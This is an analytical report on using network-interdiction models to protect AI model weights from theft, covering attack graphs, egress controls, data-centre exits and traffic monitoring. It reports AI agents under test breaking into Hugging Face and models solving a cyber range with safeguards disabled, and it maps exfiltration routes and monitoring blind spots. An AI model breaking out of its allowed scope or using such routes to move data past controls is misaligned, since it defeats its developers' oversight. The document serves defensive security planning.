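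A minimum cut also solves the problem when the defender only wants to lengthen the shortest route by the smallest possible amount. The defender has to break every route that is currently shortest, so it can ignore arcs that aren't on any of them and find a minimum cut among the rest. For networks with two-way connections and whole-number lengths, Bazgan and colleagues credit earlier researchers with a fast method for an increase of 1. They prove that the problem is already NP-hard for an increase of 2, even if every connection has length 1 and the shortest route only has to grow from 7 to 9. An increase of 2 requires the defender to break routes of two different lengths with the same few removals, and the smallest set of removals that breaks the shortest routes may do little to break the longer ones.

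### When the defender can buy length in small amounts

Much of this difficulty disappears in Fulkerson and Harding's version, where the defender pays a fixed price for each unit of added length. Suppose three routes share no arcs and have lengths 2, 12 and 20, and each unit of added length costs 1. The first 10 units of budget should go on the shortest route, which then ties with the second. The defender then has to lengthen both, so each further unit of delay costs 2. A budget of 14 brings both routes to 14, and a budget of 26 brings all three to 20, after which each further unit of delay costs 3.

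Yeh describes a general pattern in which the best plan makes a family of shortest routes equal in length across a minimum cut. This cut is calculated with the arcs' prices in place of capacities, so it is the cheapest place to lengthen all the tied routes together.

The cut can move as the budget grows. In the ten-arc network, if a unit of length costs 1 on every arc, the first unit might go on *s*→*m* and the second on *m*→*t*. The third would have to be split across all three ways through one half of the network, so it would add only a third of a unit to the attacker's route. Each extra unit of budget adds no more delay than the one before it. This pattern need not hold when the defender can only remove arcs entirely, because removing one arc can add no delay until a second is also removed.

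*An O(1)-Approximation for Minimum Spanning Tree Interdiction* (2015) explains that continuous interdiction problems, which allow arbitrarily small amounts of interdiction, are easier because researchers can often write them as a single linear program. Some problems without that allowance also have fast methods. Bazgan and colleagues note that Fulkerson and Harding's result gives one for a defender who splits a connection in two with an extra node, which adds a single step, instead of deleting the whole connection.

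Some egress controls are adjustable in this way. For example, an administrator can set a waiting period to an hour or a day. The fixed price per unit is less realistic. A system that holds outgoing files for review may cost about the same to install whether it holds them for a minute or an hour, and the burden of a longer wait falls mostly on the employees who have to wait.

### Four definitions of a successful theft

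Shortest-path interdiction treats a theft as one trip along the shortest route. Three related models keep the network and the defender's budget but give the attacker a different aim. In the formulas below, *P* is a route, uₖ is the capacity of arc *k*, pₖ is the chance of crossing it undetected, and qₖ is the lower chance once the defender interdicts it. As before, xₖ is 1 if the defender interdicts the arc, and the plan must satisfy Σₖ rₖxₖ ≤ r₀.

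| Model | What the attacker wants | What the defender solves |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest path | The route with the lowest total cost | max over *x*, min over *P*, of Σₖ∈P (cₖ + dₖxₖ) |
| Maximum flow | The most volume per unit of time, over all routes together | min over *x*, max over *y*, of the total flow from *s* to *t*, with 0 ≤ yₖ ≤ uₖ(1 − xₖ) |
| Widest path | The single route whose narrowest arc is widest | min over *x*, max over *P*, of the smallest uₖ(1 − xₖ) on *P* |
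| Most reliable path | The single route with the best chance of passing undetected | min over *x*, max over *P*, of Πₖ∈P pₖ^(1−xₖ) qₖ^xₖ |

In the maximum-flow model, yₖ is the amount of traffic on arc k rather than a yes-or-no choice, and the traffic entering each node between source and sink must equal the traffic leaving it.

**Maximum flow.** The assumption that failed for shortest paths holds for this model. Royset and Wood prove that the defender can always find a best plan inside a single cut. By the max-flow min-cut theorem, the flow that remains after the plan's removals equals the smallest remaining capacity of any cut. Removals outside the cut with that capacity do not lower it, so the defender can omit them.

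If every arc of the ten-arc network has a capacity of 1 as well as a length of 1, the two models rank the same removals in opposite orders:

| Arcs removed | Shortest route | Maximum flow |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 3 |
| *s*→*m* and *m*→*t* | 4 | 2 |
| *s*→*m* and *s*→*a* | 3 | 1 |

Two obstacles on the same route both add to its length, but only the narrower one limits how much traffic the route can carry. To reduce the total flow, the defender has to narrow parallel connections.

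The best connections to remove may not be in the minimum cut of the original network. Suppose all traffic crosses two barriers in turn. The first has two connections with a capacity of 4 each, and the second has three, with capacities of 10, 1 and 1. The first barrier is the minimum cut, with a total capacity of 8 against 12. But a defender who can remove only one connection should remove the one with a capacity of 10, which reduces the maximum flow to 2. Removing either connection in the first barrier would leave a maximum flow of 4.

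So the defender has to compare many cuts, and a large network can have too many to list. Within any one cut, choosing what to remove is a knapsack problem, which means packing the most value into a limited space. Royset and Wood note that the whole problem is strongly NP-complete, even when every removal takes the same resources.

They also compute the best plan for every budget, which helps a defender who doesn't yet know how much money will be available. They first assign each unit of budget a value in flow, so that the cost of removing an arc can be compared with its capacity. Removing the arc is worthwhile if its capacity is larger, so each arc is given the smaller of the two numbers, and an ordinary maximum-flow calculation then finds the best cut. Varying the value of a unit of budget gives the best plans for some budgets, and a search through cuts that are close to the minimum finds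 the rest. This was one to two orders of magnitude faster than using a standard integer-programming solver for the search.

Researchers still use the flow objective when the harm depends on volume. *Robust Network Flow Interdiction Problems with Applications to Counter-Narcotics* (2026) measures how much traffic a drug network can still carry after interdiction. It generates many plausible networks and compares one set of nodes chosen to work across all of them with the best set for each network. It gives every node the same interdiction cost because reliable cost data are lacking.

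**Widest path.** Edmonds and Fulkerson call the attacker's half of this problem the bottleneck path problem. Cuts matter again in Andersson's interdiction version, because to reduce the width to a given value, the defender must remove every wider arc in at least one cut, but can leave that cut's other arcs open.

In *New Solution Approaches for the Maximum-Reliability Stochastic Network Interdiction Problem*, Towle and Luedtke (2017) consider a defender who places sensors on arcs and an attacker who looks for the most reliable path, the one with the best chance of escaping detection. They treat detection on each arc as independent, so the chance of escaping detection along a path is the product of the chances on its arcs.

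Logarithms turn this product into a sum. If each arc has length −log pₖ, the most reliable path is the shortest one, and a sensor adds log(pₖ/qₖ) to the length of its arc. For example, an attacker who has a 0.9 chance of crossing one arc and a 0.8 chance of crossing the next has a 0.72 chance of crossing both. With natural logarithms, the arcs have lengths 0.105 and 0.223, which add up to about 0.329, or −log 0.72. A sensor that halves the chance of crossing either arc adds 0.693 to the path's length and reduces the overall chance to 0.36. Because the two problems are equivalent, the best sensors may also lie one behind the other on a route instead of side by side in a cut.

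The conversion does not give a finite added length when a guarded arc is certain to expose the attacker, because qₖ is then 0. Towle and Luedtke also point out that the equivalence requires the defender to know where the attacker starts and finishes. Their model drops this requirement and averages the attacker's chances over several possible pairs of start and finish.

### One network, four best plans

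The four models can recommend four different closures on the same network. Suppose an attacker has these ways out:

| Way out | Length (days of work) | Capacity (units per hour) | Chance of passing undetected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Wide | 6 | 10 | 0.6 |
| Bundle | 5 | 4 on each of four branches | 0.7 |
| Quiet | 8 | 1 | 0.9 |

The bundle's four branches run in parallel after one shared arc with a capacity of 16. Each branch completes a route with the length and chance shown in the table. The other routes out are separate. The defender can close one arc.

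| What the defender closes | Shortest path | Maximum flow | Widest path | Most reliable path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 29 | 10 | 0.9 |
| Cheap | **5** | 27 | 10 | 0.9 |
| Wide | 1 | 19 | **4** | 0.9 |
| Shared arc of the bundle | 1 | **13** | 10 | 0.9 |
| Quiet | 1 | 28 | 10 | **0.7** |

The best result in each column is in bold, and each plan is best in exactly one column. Closing the easiest way out multiplies the attacker's minimum effort by five but reduces the maximum copying rate by only 7%. Closing the bundle more than halves that rate but leaves the minimum effort unchanged.

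### Which model fits a very large file?

The argument for maximum flow is that a thief can divide a file. Suppose a company limits two outgoing connections so that each would take ten days to carry a full copy of the weights. A shortest-path model that measures length in days puts the attacker's time at ten days, but an attacker who sends half the file through each connection needs only five. With ten such connections, the copy takes one day, while the shortest-path answer is still ten. The error grows with the number of connections, so it is largest in the networks where guarding only a few connections looks most attractive.

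A maximum-flow model can also represent an egress bandwidth limit directly, as a reduction in an arc's capacity. In Royset and Wood's basic model, interdiction destroys an arc completely, but they note that only simple changes are needed to allow partial interdiction. A widest-path model keeps the capacities but limits the attacker to one route. It suits a thief who controls a single way out, but understates how fast a thief who controls several could move the weights.

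The argument for shortest path is that it counts the work an intruder must do before the transfer, which maximum flow leaves out. The intruder has to gain access, reach the machines that hold the weights and gain control of a way out. These steps take money and time, which add up along a route. Much of this is spent only once, whether the file is a megabyte or several terabytes. In the example above, the thief reaches the full rate of 29 only by using seven routes at once. One of them takes eight days' work to open and raises the rate from 28 to 29, which few thieves would think worthwhile.

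Using several routes may also increase the risk of discovery. If a thief has a 0.9 chance of escaping notice on each of five routes, and the chances are independent, the chance of escaping notice on all five is 0.59. A patient thief may therefore prefer one slow connection. The reliability model reflects part of this, but it gives each arc a fixed chance of detection, however much data crosses it. This is a serious omission for weights, because the size of the file is one of the main reasons to expect someone to notice the copying.

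Shortest path and maximum flow are closely related problems. Zhou and colleagues treat shortest-path interdiction as a special case of minimum-cost-flow interdiction, in which the attacker ships goods as cheaply as possible and the defender raises the cost of using arcs. If the attacker ships a single unit and the arcs have no capacity limits, this becomes the shortest-path problem. The simplification is harmless if one route can carry the whole file before anyone reacts, because the thief then has no reason to use a second.

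Bandwidth limits remove that reason for ignoring capacity. The tighter the limit on each connection, the more a thief gains by using several, and the less accurately the shortest path predicts how long the copying will take. A company that relies on such limits should judge them by the total flow they allow and apply them across a complete cut, since a thief could copy the weights through a single unlimited connection. By contrast, a company can usefully place several controls that make the intrusion itself harder one behind another, because the effort they require from the attacker adds up along a route.

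## Has interdiction been tested on computer networks, and where do its costs come from?

Researchers have applied interdiction to computer intrusion since at least 2013, and to networks with thousands of nodes since 2021. They have mostly shown that the calculation works. In the studies with the fullest published results, the networks were synthetic, the attacker was a path-finding routine, and the researchers chose the arc lengths themselves.

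### How a computer system becomes a network

An attack graph is a network whose arcs are the steps an intruder could take through a computer system. Researchers disagree about what the nodes and arcs should stand for. *Practical Fixed-Parameter Algorithms for Defending Active Directory Style Attack Graphs* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2021) cites a survey of more than 180 attack graphs and attack trees that found over 90 definitions.

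*Minimizing expected maximum risk from cyber-Attacks with probabilistic attack success* (Bhuiyan, Nandi and colleagues, 2016) uses a common design in which each node is a state the attack has reached and each arc is a single action that leads to another state. This design can describe almost any intrusion, but the graph soon becomes enormous. A system with 20 features that an intruder could switch on or off has more than a million possible states.

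Graphs of Active Directory, Microsoft's account system, are much smaller because they have one node for each computer, account or security group. An arc from A to B means someone who controls A can gain control of B, either through access the organisation has granted or a known weakness. The source is usually an ordinary employee's account, and the sink is Domain Admin, the account with the most privileges.

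The tool BloodHound draws these graphs and finds the shortest path to Domain Admin, counting every step as 1. Both administrators and intruders use it, so the assumption that the attacker knows the network and takes the shortest path is more realistic here than for the smuggler.

The defender can close an arc by revoking the access it represents, and some models also treat monitoring an arc as a way of blocking it. Both take staff time. *Scalable Edge Blocking Algorithms for Defending Active Directory Style Attack Graphs* (Guo, Ward and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an administrator who needs an hour to audit and close one connection, and so can close eight in a working day. Some arcs have to stay open because people need them to do their jobs. Choosing which eight of the rest to close is an interdiction problem with a budget of eight.

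Shortest-path interdiction doesn't fit computer networks perfectly. The basic formula gives each arc a separate cost, but installing one software update may remove the same weakness from hundreds of machines. In a path model, reaching one node is also enough to attempt the next step, but an intruder may need two things at once, such as a password and a physical access card.

*Optimal Interdiction of Attack Plans* (Letchford and Vorobeychik, 2013) avoids both problems by replacing the fixed network with a list of actions the attacker can take. Each action becomes available once the attacker has everything it requires. One fix can remove several actions, and the attacker then makes the best plan from those that are left. This model is more realistic, but the resulting problem is harder to solve, in a class that most computer scientists believe to be harder than NP.

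### What the studies found

Letchford and Vorobeychik tested their method on problems from a 2006 competition for planning software. The smallest had 46 possible actions and one goal, and the largest had 490 actions and 27 goals. The defender had no fixed budget but weighed a cost of 1 unit per blocked action against the losses from any goals the attacker reached. The fastest version of the method took between 10 and 100 seconds on all but one problem. The problems did not describe a computer network, so the experiment is evidence about computing time but not about security.

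*Interdicting attack graphs to protect organizations from cyber attacks* (Nandi, Medal and Vadlamani, 2016) applies a bilevel defender-attacker model to attack graphs. *Risk-Averse Bi-Level Stochastic Network Interdiction Model for Cyber-Security Risk Management* (Bhuiyan, Medal and colleagues, 2019) models a defender who does not know the attacker's budget. In its tests on 100-node graphs, a set of shortcuts reduced average computing time by 71%.

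Their model clearly outperformed simpler ones when a few attackers might have far larger budgets than the rest, and when the defender was strongly averse to risk. A company guarding model weights probably meets both conditions. Most of its likely attackers have modest budgets but a few states could spend enormous sums, and the company has reason to be averse to risk because it cannot undo a theft.

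Guo and his colleagues give the most detailed results for anything resembling a company's network. They used synthetic Active Directory graphs because an organisation's real graph is sensitive. The main generator came from the team behind BloodHound, and their 2021 paper kept only the layout it produced. With 2,000 computers, the graph had 5,997 nodes and 18,795 arcs, but only 339 nodes had any route to Domain Admin.

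In one test, the intruder started from one of five accounts chosen at random, and the defender could close ten arcs. Every step had a 5% chance of failing. The best plan reduced the intruder's average chance of success to 30.8%. A greedy method, which repeatedly closes the single arc that helps most, left it at 48.3%.

Greedy planning failed for the same reason as in Yeh's example of two equally short routes, where closing one achieves nothing until the other is closed too. After the researchers removed just four nodes to get rid of loops in the graph, the greedy method found the best plan in all ten trials. It failed in four of ten once they added duplicate routes. A security team that ranks fixes one by one may therefore do very well or very badly, depending on details of the network that are hard to see without running the full calculation.

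The 2022 paper by Guo and colleagues shows the same thing on three synthetic graphs. In this version the attacker picks the best of 20 starting points, and the defender tries to reduce the attacker's chance of success along the best remaining path. The table gives that chance, averaged over ten trials.

| Synthetic network | Closures allowed | Greedy plan | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,997 nodes, 18,795 arcs | 5 | 52.1% | 48.0% |
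| 5,997 nodes, 18,795 arcs | 10 | 49.9% | 26.3% |
| 12,001 nodes, 45,780 arcs | 5 | 37.6% | 37.3% |
| 12,001 nodes, 45,780 arcs | 10 | 37.6% | 11.7% |
| 3,015 nodes, 12,775 arcs | 5 | 44.8% | 40.9% |
| 3,015 nodes, 12,775 arcs | 10 | 44.8% | 31.5% |

On the largest network, the greedy plan and the best plan perform almost equally well with five closures. Going from five closures to ten lowers the attacker's chance of success from 37.3% to 11.7% under the best plan, but doesn't lower it under the greedy plan. An integer program found the best plan in a few hundredths of a second, so there is little reason to settle for the greedy plan on graphs like these.

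The researchers also tried random closures, where the attacker knows how likely each arc is to be closed but not which ones are currently closed. With ten closures on the largest network, this reduced the attacker's chance of success to about 2%. On the 5,997-node network, random closures gave no improvement. They seem better suited to monitoring that a team can move around than to permissions that employees need to rely on.

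The researchers assumed in these experiments that arcs far from Domain Admin were more likely to be closable, reasoning that those arcs tend to be individual employees' accesses, while arcs close to it connect servers and administrators. The defender may therefore be least free to close arcs at chokepoints, where the network is narrowest.

### More realistic intruders

A related study, *Defending Active Directory by Combining Neural Network based Dynamic Program* (2022), used a search method modelled on evolution and came within 1% of the best defence on a graph called R500. Researchers have since worked on network size and intruder behaviour.

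*Co-Evolutionary Defence of Active Directory Attack Graphs via GNN-Approximated Dynamic Programming* (2025) gives each arc three probabilities: that the intruder succeeds, fails or is detected. Detection ends the attack, but after a failure the intruder can try another arc from anywhere already reached. This makes an arc's length harder to define, because it can't depend on the chance of success alone. Suppose two arcs each offer a 50% chance of success, and the remaining 50% is detection on the first arc but undetected failure on the second. The second arc is much more attractive because the intruder can try another arc after failing.

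*Security Games on Series-Parallel Attack Graphs with Adaptive Attackers* (2026) similarly criticises the single-path model because a strategic intruder need not commit to one route. It studies networks built by repeatedly joining components in series or in parallel, including some from established benchmarks for analysing system failures.

*Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening* studies a different defence, in which the defender places honeypots, decoys that imitate useful targets and that only some intruders can recognise. The method handled about 100,000 nodes and 1 million arcs, and also worked on graphs that change over time. That is roughly eight times as many nodes as the largest network in the 2022 experiments, so network size is unlikely to stop a company from using these models.

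The lack of field testing is a bigger obstacle. In the experiments by Guo and colleagues and by Letchford and Vorobeychik, no person or AI system tried to break into anything. The simulated attacker used the same graph and numbers the defender had used to choose the plan. A success rate of 26.3% is therefore correct if the graph is complete and every failure rate is right, but it could otherwise be far off. No published study appears to have applied an interdiction plan to a working network and tested it against live intruders.

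### Where arc lengths come from

BloodHound gives every arc a length of 1 instead of estimating lengths. Guo and colleagues' 2021 experiments do much the same by giving every step a 5% failure rate, which makes the path with the fewest steps the best one. Their 2022 experiments use a 20% failure rate for steps that depend on an account being in use on a particular computer, and 5% for all others. The reliability model's logarithms convert these rates to lengths of 0.223 and 0.051, so an intruder would do better to take four ordinary steps than one riskier step. The researchers had a reason for making the first kind of step riskier, but the failure rates are assumptions.

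**Vulnerability scores** are the most plentiful source of numbers. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to decide which software flaws to fix first, rates each flaw's severity from 0 to 10. It wasn't designed to produce arc lengths. A flaw that scores 8 is not twice as easy to exploit as one that scores 4, and the sum of the scores along a path has no clear meaning. Many arcs in an Active Directory graph have no score because they are legitimate permissions.

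**Expert judgement** can cover every arc, including those that nobody has tried to cross. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025) divides an attack into steps and estimates the probability of success from expert review, threat intelligence and past cases. These estimates describe attacks with little or no help from AI, so the paper then uses AI systems' scores on security benchmarks to infer how much to adjust them. This is a sensible way to update old figures, but it adds another uncertain step, which is inferring an intruder's success against a defended company from a benchmark score.

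**Penetration tests**, in which an organisation hires people to break into its own systems, provide evidence from the real network, but their coverage is narrow. Testers have limited time and concentrate on the routes that look easiest. An interdiction model also needs lengths for the routes an intruder would turn to after the defender closed the easy ones, and a test that succeeded by an easy route provides little evidence about those.

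**Cyber ranges** are simulated networks built for attack exercises. Testers can run the same attack many times, change one control and run it again, which is almost impossible on a live system. But the simulated network has to resemble the one the defender wants to protect.

Letchford and Vorobeychik show that if an attacker can retry a failed action without limit, the right cost to use as the action's length is the price of one attempt divided by its chance of success. A step that costs $100 per attempt and works a quarter of the time has an expected cost of $400. This holds only if failure has no other consequences. If each failure might alert the defender, the chance of detection can matter much more than the money.

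The same authors call it "a severe simplification" to assume that the defender knows the attacker's costs and abilities. They extended their model to cover up to nine types of attacker with different starting abilities. In three of the four problems they tried, planning for a single merged type worked almost as well as planning for all the types. This is mildly encouraging, but the four problems were among the smallest in their set, and they couldn't try larger ones because they ran out of memory.

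### How one wrong length changes the plan

Suppose three separate routes lead out of a network, and the defender can close two of them. The defender estimates that an intruder would need 4 days of work to use route A, 6 for route B and 9 for route C. Based on these estimates, the defender would close A and B, leaving the intruder with 9 days of work. The table shows what happens if the estimates for A and B are right but the estimate for C is wrong.

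| True length of route C | Days left after closing A and B | Best plan | Days left under the best plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9, as estimated | 9 | Close A and B | 9 |
| 7 | 7 | Close A and B | 7 |
| 5 | 5 | Close A and C | 6 |
| 2 | 2 | Close A and C | 6 |

An error of two days leaves the plan unchanged, although the plan achieves less than the defender expected. If the true length of C is below 6, the defender has closed the wrong pair. If it is 2, the defender has spent the whole budget and left open the easiest route in the network. The plan has then gained nothing, because the intruder needs 2 days, the same as before any closures.

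Overestimating a route's length is dangerous because the defender may dismiss the route as too difficult, and penetration testers are least likely to try it. If every true length is at least as great as its estimate, the intruder's best route is at least as long as the model predicted. The plan then provides at least the predicted protection, though it may not be the best plan. This guarantee may not hold if an estimate is too high. A cautious defender should therefore enter the lowest plausible length for each route, especially for untested routes.

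### How quickly a length can fall

Accurate estimates of lengths can soon become wrong. The UK government's AI Security Institute (2026) reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* how three OpenAI models performed on its hardest cyber range to date. Zero Energy simulates a company network with stronger security controls than the institute's earlier range, The Last Ones, and no deliberately planted way in. The institute had reported only in April that a model, Claude Mythos Preview, had completed The Last Ones for the first time.

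GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra solved Zero Energy in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the costs:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

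Between one Astra model and the next, the median cost fell by 61% and the median time by 64%. GPT-5.6 Sol came out in July, and the institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Someone who had estimated the length of this route from the July model's failures might have considered it closed, and would have been wrong within four months. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the institute cautioned that the older model might have succeeded with more time, more computing or different instructions.

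The $168 figure applies to an attacker whose model has no safeguards against misuse, because the institute had switched them off for the test. No security team was watching or responding. A setup mistake also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the institute had intended. They had no login credentials, but Thesis9 reports that the institute regards the runs as starting from an assumed compromise, as if the attacker already had a foothold.

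In the interdiction model, $168 is the length of a route that starts partway through the network and on which detection carries no penalty. An intruder starting from outside would also have to pay to get in. The next version of the range will test an outside start and an existing foothold separately, which should give a cost for each part of the route. The AI models had no internet access, so the test did not measure the cost of moving data out, let alone terabytes of it.

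The range was smaller than most corporate networks and had no cloud systems or real users. This made the test easier than a real attack because there was less to search, but it may also have made it harder because there were fewer ways in. The institute considers the results a lower bound on what the models can do.

The length of a route can vary between runs even when every condition is fixed. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, less than a third of the median. If failed attempts have no consequences, an attacker can start many runs at once and stop when the first succeeds. But if defenders are watching, each extra run gives them another chance to notice the attack. The length assigned to the route should therefore depend partly on the defence, even before the defender interdicts anything.

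Shortening every route by the same proportion can change the best plan. Suppose two separate routes take an intruder 10 and 16 hours, and the defender can install two controls that each add 4 hours. The defender should put both on the shorter route, which raises it to 18 hours and leaves the 16-hour route as the fastest. Now suppose better tools cut the routes to 4 and 6.4 hours, but each control still adds 4 hours because it requires waiting for a person's approval. Under the old plan, the fastest route takes 6.4 hours. Moving one control to the other route would raise that to 8 hours.

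If the defender closes connections completely, reducing the length of every route by the same percentage leaves the best plan unchanged, though whatever route remains open becomes shorter. But there is no reason to expect AI to reduce every length equally. It may shorten steps that involve searching through software much more than steps that require someone inside the building. A plan based on last year's lengths could therefore guard the wrong connections, even if those lengths were accurate at the time.

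Automated attackers could also provide the test that the interdiction studies lack. They could attack a simulated network twelve times before a set of closures and twelve times after it. Comparing the runs would show whether the closures delay an intruder who has never seen the defender's graph and may find a route that is missing from it. The runs would cost about $4,000 in model usage at GPT-6.2 Astra's median price. Building the simulation would cost far more, since Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure.

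## What do public documents show about the ways out of a data centre?

The Active Directory studies and the Zero Energy test both stopped inside the network. A thief who wants model weights would still have to get a very large file out of the building.

To model this last step, a defender needs a list of exits and needs to know whether the company can close each one, can only make it slower or riskier to use, or must keep it open to stay in business. Cloud providers, standards bodies and security researchers have published enough to answer this for common types of exit, but not for any particular company.

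### How data leaves a cloud network

On Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, a company can keep its applications in private networks that outsiders cannot contact directly. Many of these applications still have to reach the internet, and AWS's *Centralized egress to internet* gives reasons such as downloading software libraries, security patches and operating-system updates. The applications connect through a gateway that allows outgoing connections but blocks incoming ones. The gateway is meant for bringing data in, but it is also an exit, because a machine has to send a request before it can download anything.

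A company with forty private networks could give each one its own gateway, but it would then have forty exits to watch. AWS's *Centralized egress* describes sending all internet-bound traffic through one inspection point instead, where the company can permit only certain domains, ports or protocols. AWS also sells a firewall for this point, which can filter outgoing traffic by address or content to stop possible data loss.

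In the model, centralising egress makes forty arcs meet at one node, so the defender can install one good control instead of forty. AWS's *Architecture overview* describes both separate and shared layouts for egress proxies, which are machines that make outside connections on behalf of others. Separate proxies let the company control each network independently, while a shared proxy applies the same rules to all of them. If an intruder can move freely between the networks, forty separate proxies protect no better than the weakest of them, because the shortest route will go through that one. With a shared proxy, however, one mistake in the rules can open the exit for every network at once.

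Some traffic bypasses the shared gateway through private links, each of which connects a company's network to one particular service without crossing the public internet. Barking Iguana's *How to Centralise Egress for Many VPCs* explains that such links reduce the traffic that needs a central gateway but do not replace it. This is usually worthwhile for the defender, since a link to one service is much less useful to a thief than a gateway to the whole internet. But guarding the gateway closes off the network only if none of the linked services can pass the data on.

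OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes this pattern in the company's own research environment, which it built on Microsoft's cloud. The environment blocked outgoing traffic by default and allowed connections only to listed destinations. OpenAI kept the list short by using private links where it could, including for the storage that held weights. Access to that storage required approval from several people and expired after a set time. OpenAI added that research sometimes makes exceptions vital, with other controls to compensate. In the model, blocking by default removes every arc that is not on the list, and each exception puts one back.

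### The four zones of an AI data centre

An AI data centre has more kinds of exit than this. Guo and Tomlinson (2026), in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft from the US standards agency NIST, divide such a site's computing environment into four zones:

- The computing zone contains the chips that train and run models.
- The storage zone holds training data and saved models.
- The access zone connects the site to the outside, for customers, researchers and administrators.
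- The management zone contains the tools that configure and monitor everything else.

They based this layout on features that most AI data centres share, so it does not show any real site.

Data normally leaves through one of two kinds of machine in the access zone. An AI gateway receives customers' requests, passes them to the servers that run the model and sends back the answers. It can also limit the rate of requests and filter out sensitive information. A data transfer node moves files in bulk between the site's storage and storage elsewhere. A thief with terabytes to move would greatly prefer the transfer node, because it is designed for large transfers. A defender who measured path length by the number of steps an intruder has to take might rate the two exits about the same.

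Guo and Tomlinson call the AI gateway "a critical security chokepoint" and want companies to monitor it rigorously. It is a chokepoint for customers' requests, but not in the interdiction model's sense, because a route through a transfer node or the management zone avoids it. A company may also put a gateway inside the computing zone, for example to serve AI agents, so one site could have several. Guo and Tomlinson list interface inventory management among the main weaknesses of AI gateways, which suggests that some companies do not know exactly how many interfaces they have.

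The management zone has its own network. Servers contain a small separate computer, the baseboard management controller, that lets administrators monitor, restart and troubleshoot the server remotely. It works independently of the server's operating system, so security software on the server may not detect its activity. A defender who mapped only the network that customers use would miss this second network, even though it reaches machines throughout the site.

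A break-in on the management network can spread across a whole cluster of machines, according to *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a review of existing standards by the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank. The foundation recommends isolating this network and giving it the highest level of protection. Removing it would be impractical because somebody has to be able to reach failed hardware, and Guo and Tomlinson report that hardware at the largest sites fails daily and sometimes hourly.

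Companies also connect data centres with fast long-distance lines so that several sites can share the training of a large model, since one site may not have enough power, space or cooling. Guo and Tomlinson warn that attackers could intercept traffic on these lines. A company can encrypt the traffic, but it cannot slow the lines much without slowing the training. A thief could also use the lines to move weights from one site and take them out through another. A well-guarded site with a fast link to a badly guarded one may therefore be only slightly safer than the badly guarded site.

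The NIST draft leaves the building, power and cooling systems, staff and supply chain to separate work. A set of arcs that cuts the computing environment off from the internet could therefore leave other routes open. Even within the computing environment, Guo and Tomlinson find that companies lack established security standards made for AI data centres. They add that the speed and complexity of these sites make it hard to log activity and detect anomalies as they happen.

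Ownership causes a different problem, because several companies may share a data centre and the owner of a model may not own the building. Guo and Tomlinson describe a three-way "trust dilemma" in which the users, the model's owner and the operator of the data centre each have something to protect from the others. The interdiction model has one defender with one budget, but a company that rents its computers can buy controls only for the arcs it manages and has to rely on its landlord for the rest.

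### What it costs to watch the traffic

Network engineers call traffic between a data centre and the outside world "north-south", and traffic between machines inside it "east-west". At a site that trains AI models, the east-west traffic is far larger, because thousands of chips have to exchange results continually to work as one computer.

A network tap copies passing traffic for inspection without interrupting it. Taps at the edge of a site are very cheap compared with the site itself, according to nacicankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, a research note last updated in April 2026. The estimate goes as follows:

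1. A unit of 256 chips produces about 385,000 tokens of output per second.
2. Each token leaves the site with a lot of formatting around it, about 250 bytes in all. The unit therefore sends out about 0.77 gigabits per second.
3. A data centre with 200,000 chips has just under 800 such units, which together send out about 600 gigabits per second.
4. In case other kinds of traffic are much larger, the note multiplies this by 100.
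5. Handling that much traffic would take about 150 processors at $5,000 each and 300 optical transceivers at $450 each, or $885,000 in total.

A real data centre built from similar units cost about $9.3 billion, so the taps would add roughly 0.01% to that. The table compares this with the estimates for traffic inside the site, and its third column applies the percentages to the same $9.3 billion.

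| Where the taps go | Share of the data centre's cost | Cost at a $9.3 billion site | What they could record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge of the site | About 0.01% | About $0.9 million | All traffic |
| Storage network | 0.3–0.5% | $28–47 million | Probably a fingerprint of all traffic |
| Optical links between chips | 0.2–1.5% | $19–140 million | Random samples |

Even the expensive taps would miss a lot of traffic. Within a rack, many chips communicate over copper wires, whose signal is harder to split than the light in a fibre. The note adds that some groups of Google's chips contain more than 9,000 processors, so a whole training run could take place without sending data over a link between groups. The Foundation for American Innovation likewise found that existing standards rely on inspection points that the networks between AI chips lack.

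nacicankaya wrote the note with a different use in mind, letting inspectors check whether a data centre's operator is keeping to an international agreement. The case for watching the edge is even stronger when the aim is to prevent theft. Weights cross the internal networks whenever a server loads the model, so finding them there is not evidence of theft, but they should never appear at the edge of a site that sends out only answers.

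This works only if all outside traffic crosses the edge that the company is watching, which nacicankaya notes depends on the facility having no other connection to the outside. There is also no standard layout. Some sites keep storage, computing and customer traffic on physically separate networks, while others combine parts of them.

A tap also only records traffic, so someone still has to recognise a theft in the recording. At 600 gigabits per second, 4.5 terabytes leave the site every minute. Interpreting activity can cost far more than copying it. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that the company's automated monitoring of AI models uses about 20% as much computing power as running those models. This monitoring looks for dangerous behaviour by the models, including data theft, so the figure is not an estimate for inspecting outgoing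 traffic. But it suggests that the taps would be a small part of the total cost.

### What closing exits cost one company

OpenAI built that monitoring system during a wider effort to isolate its research systems. In the summer of 2026, AI agents it was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. OpenAI responded by separating risky work more strictly from the internet and removing shared services that might be vulnerable. It designed the new controls so that no single compromise would give unauthorised access to the internet or to another internal network.

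If each compromise counts as one step, as in BloodHound's graphs, this rule requires the shortest unauthorised route to the internet to have at least two steps. It does not make the second step difficult, so an intruder who can use the same flaw twice may find a two-step route little harder than a one-step route.

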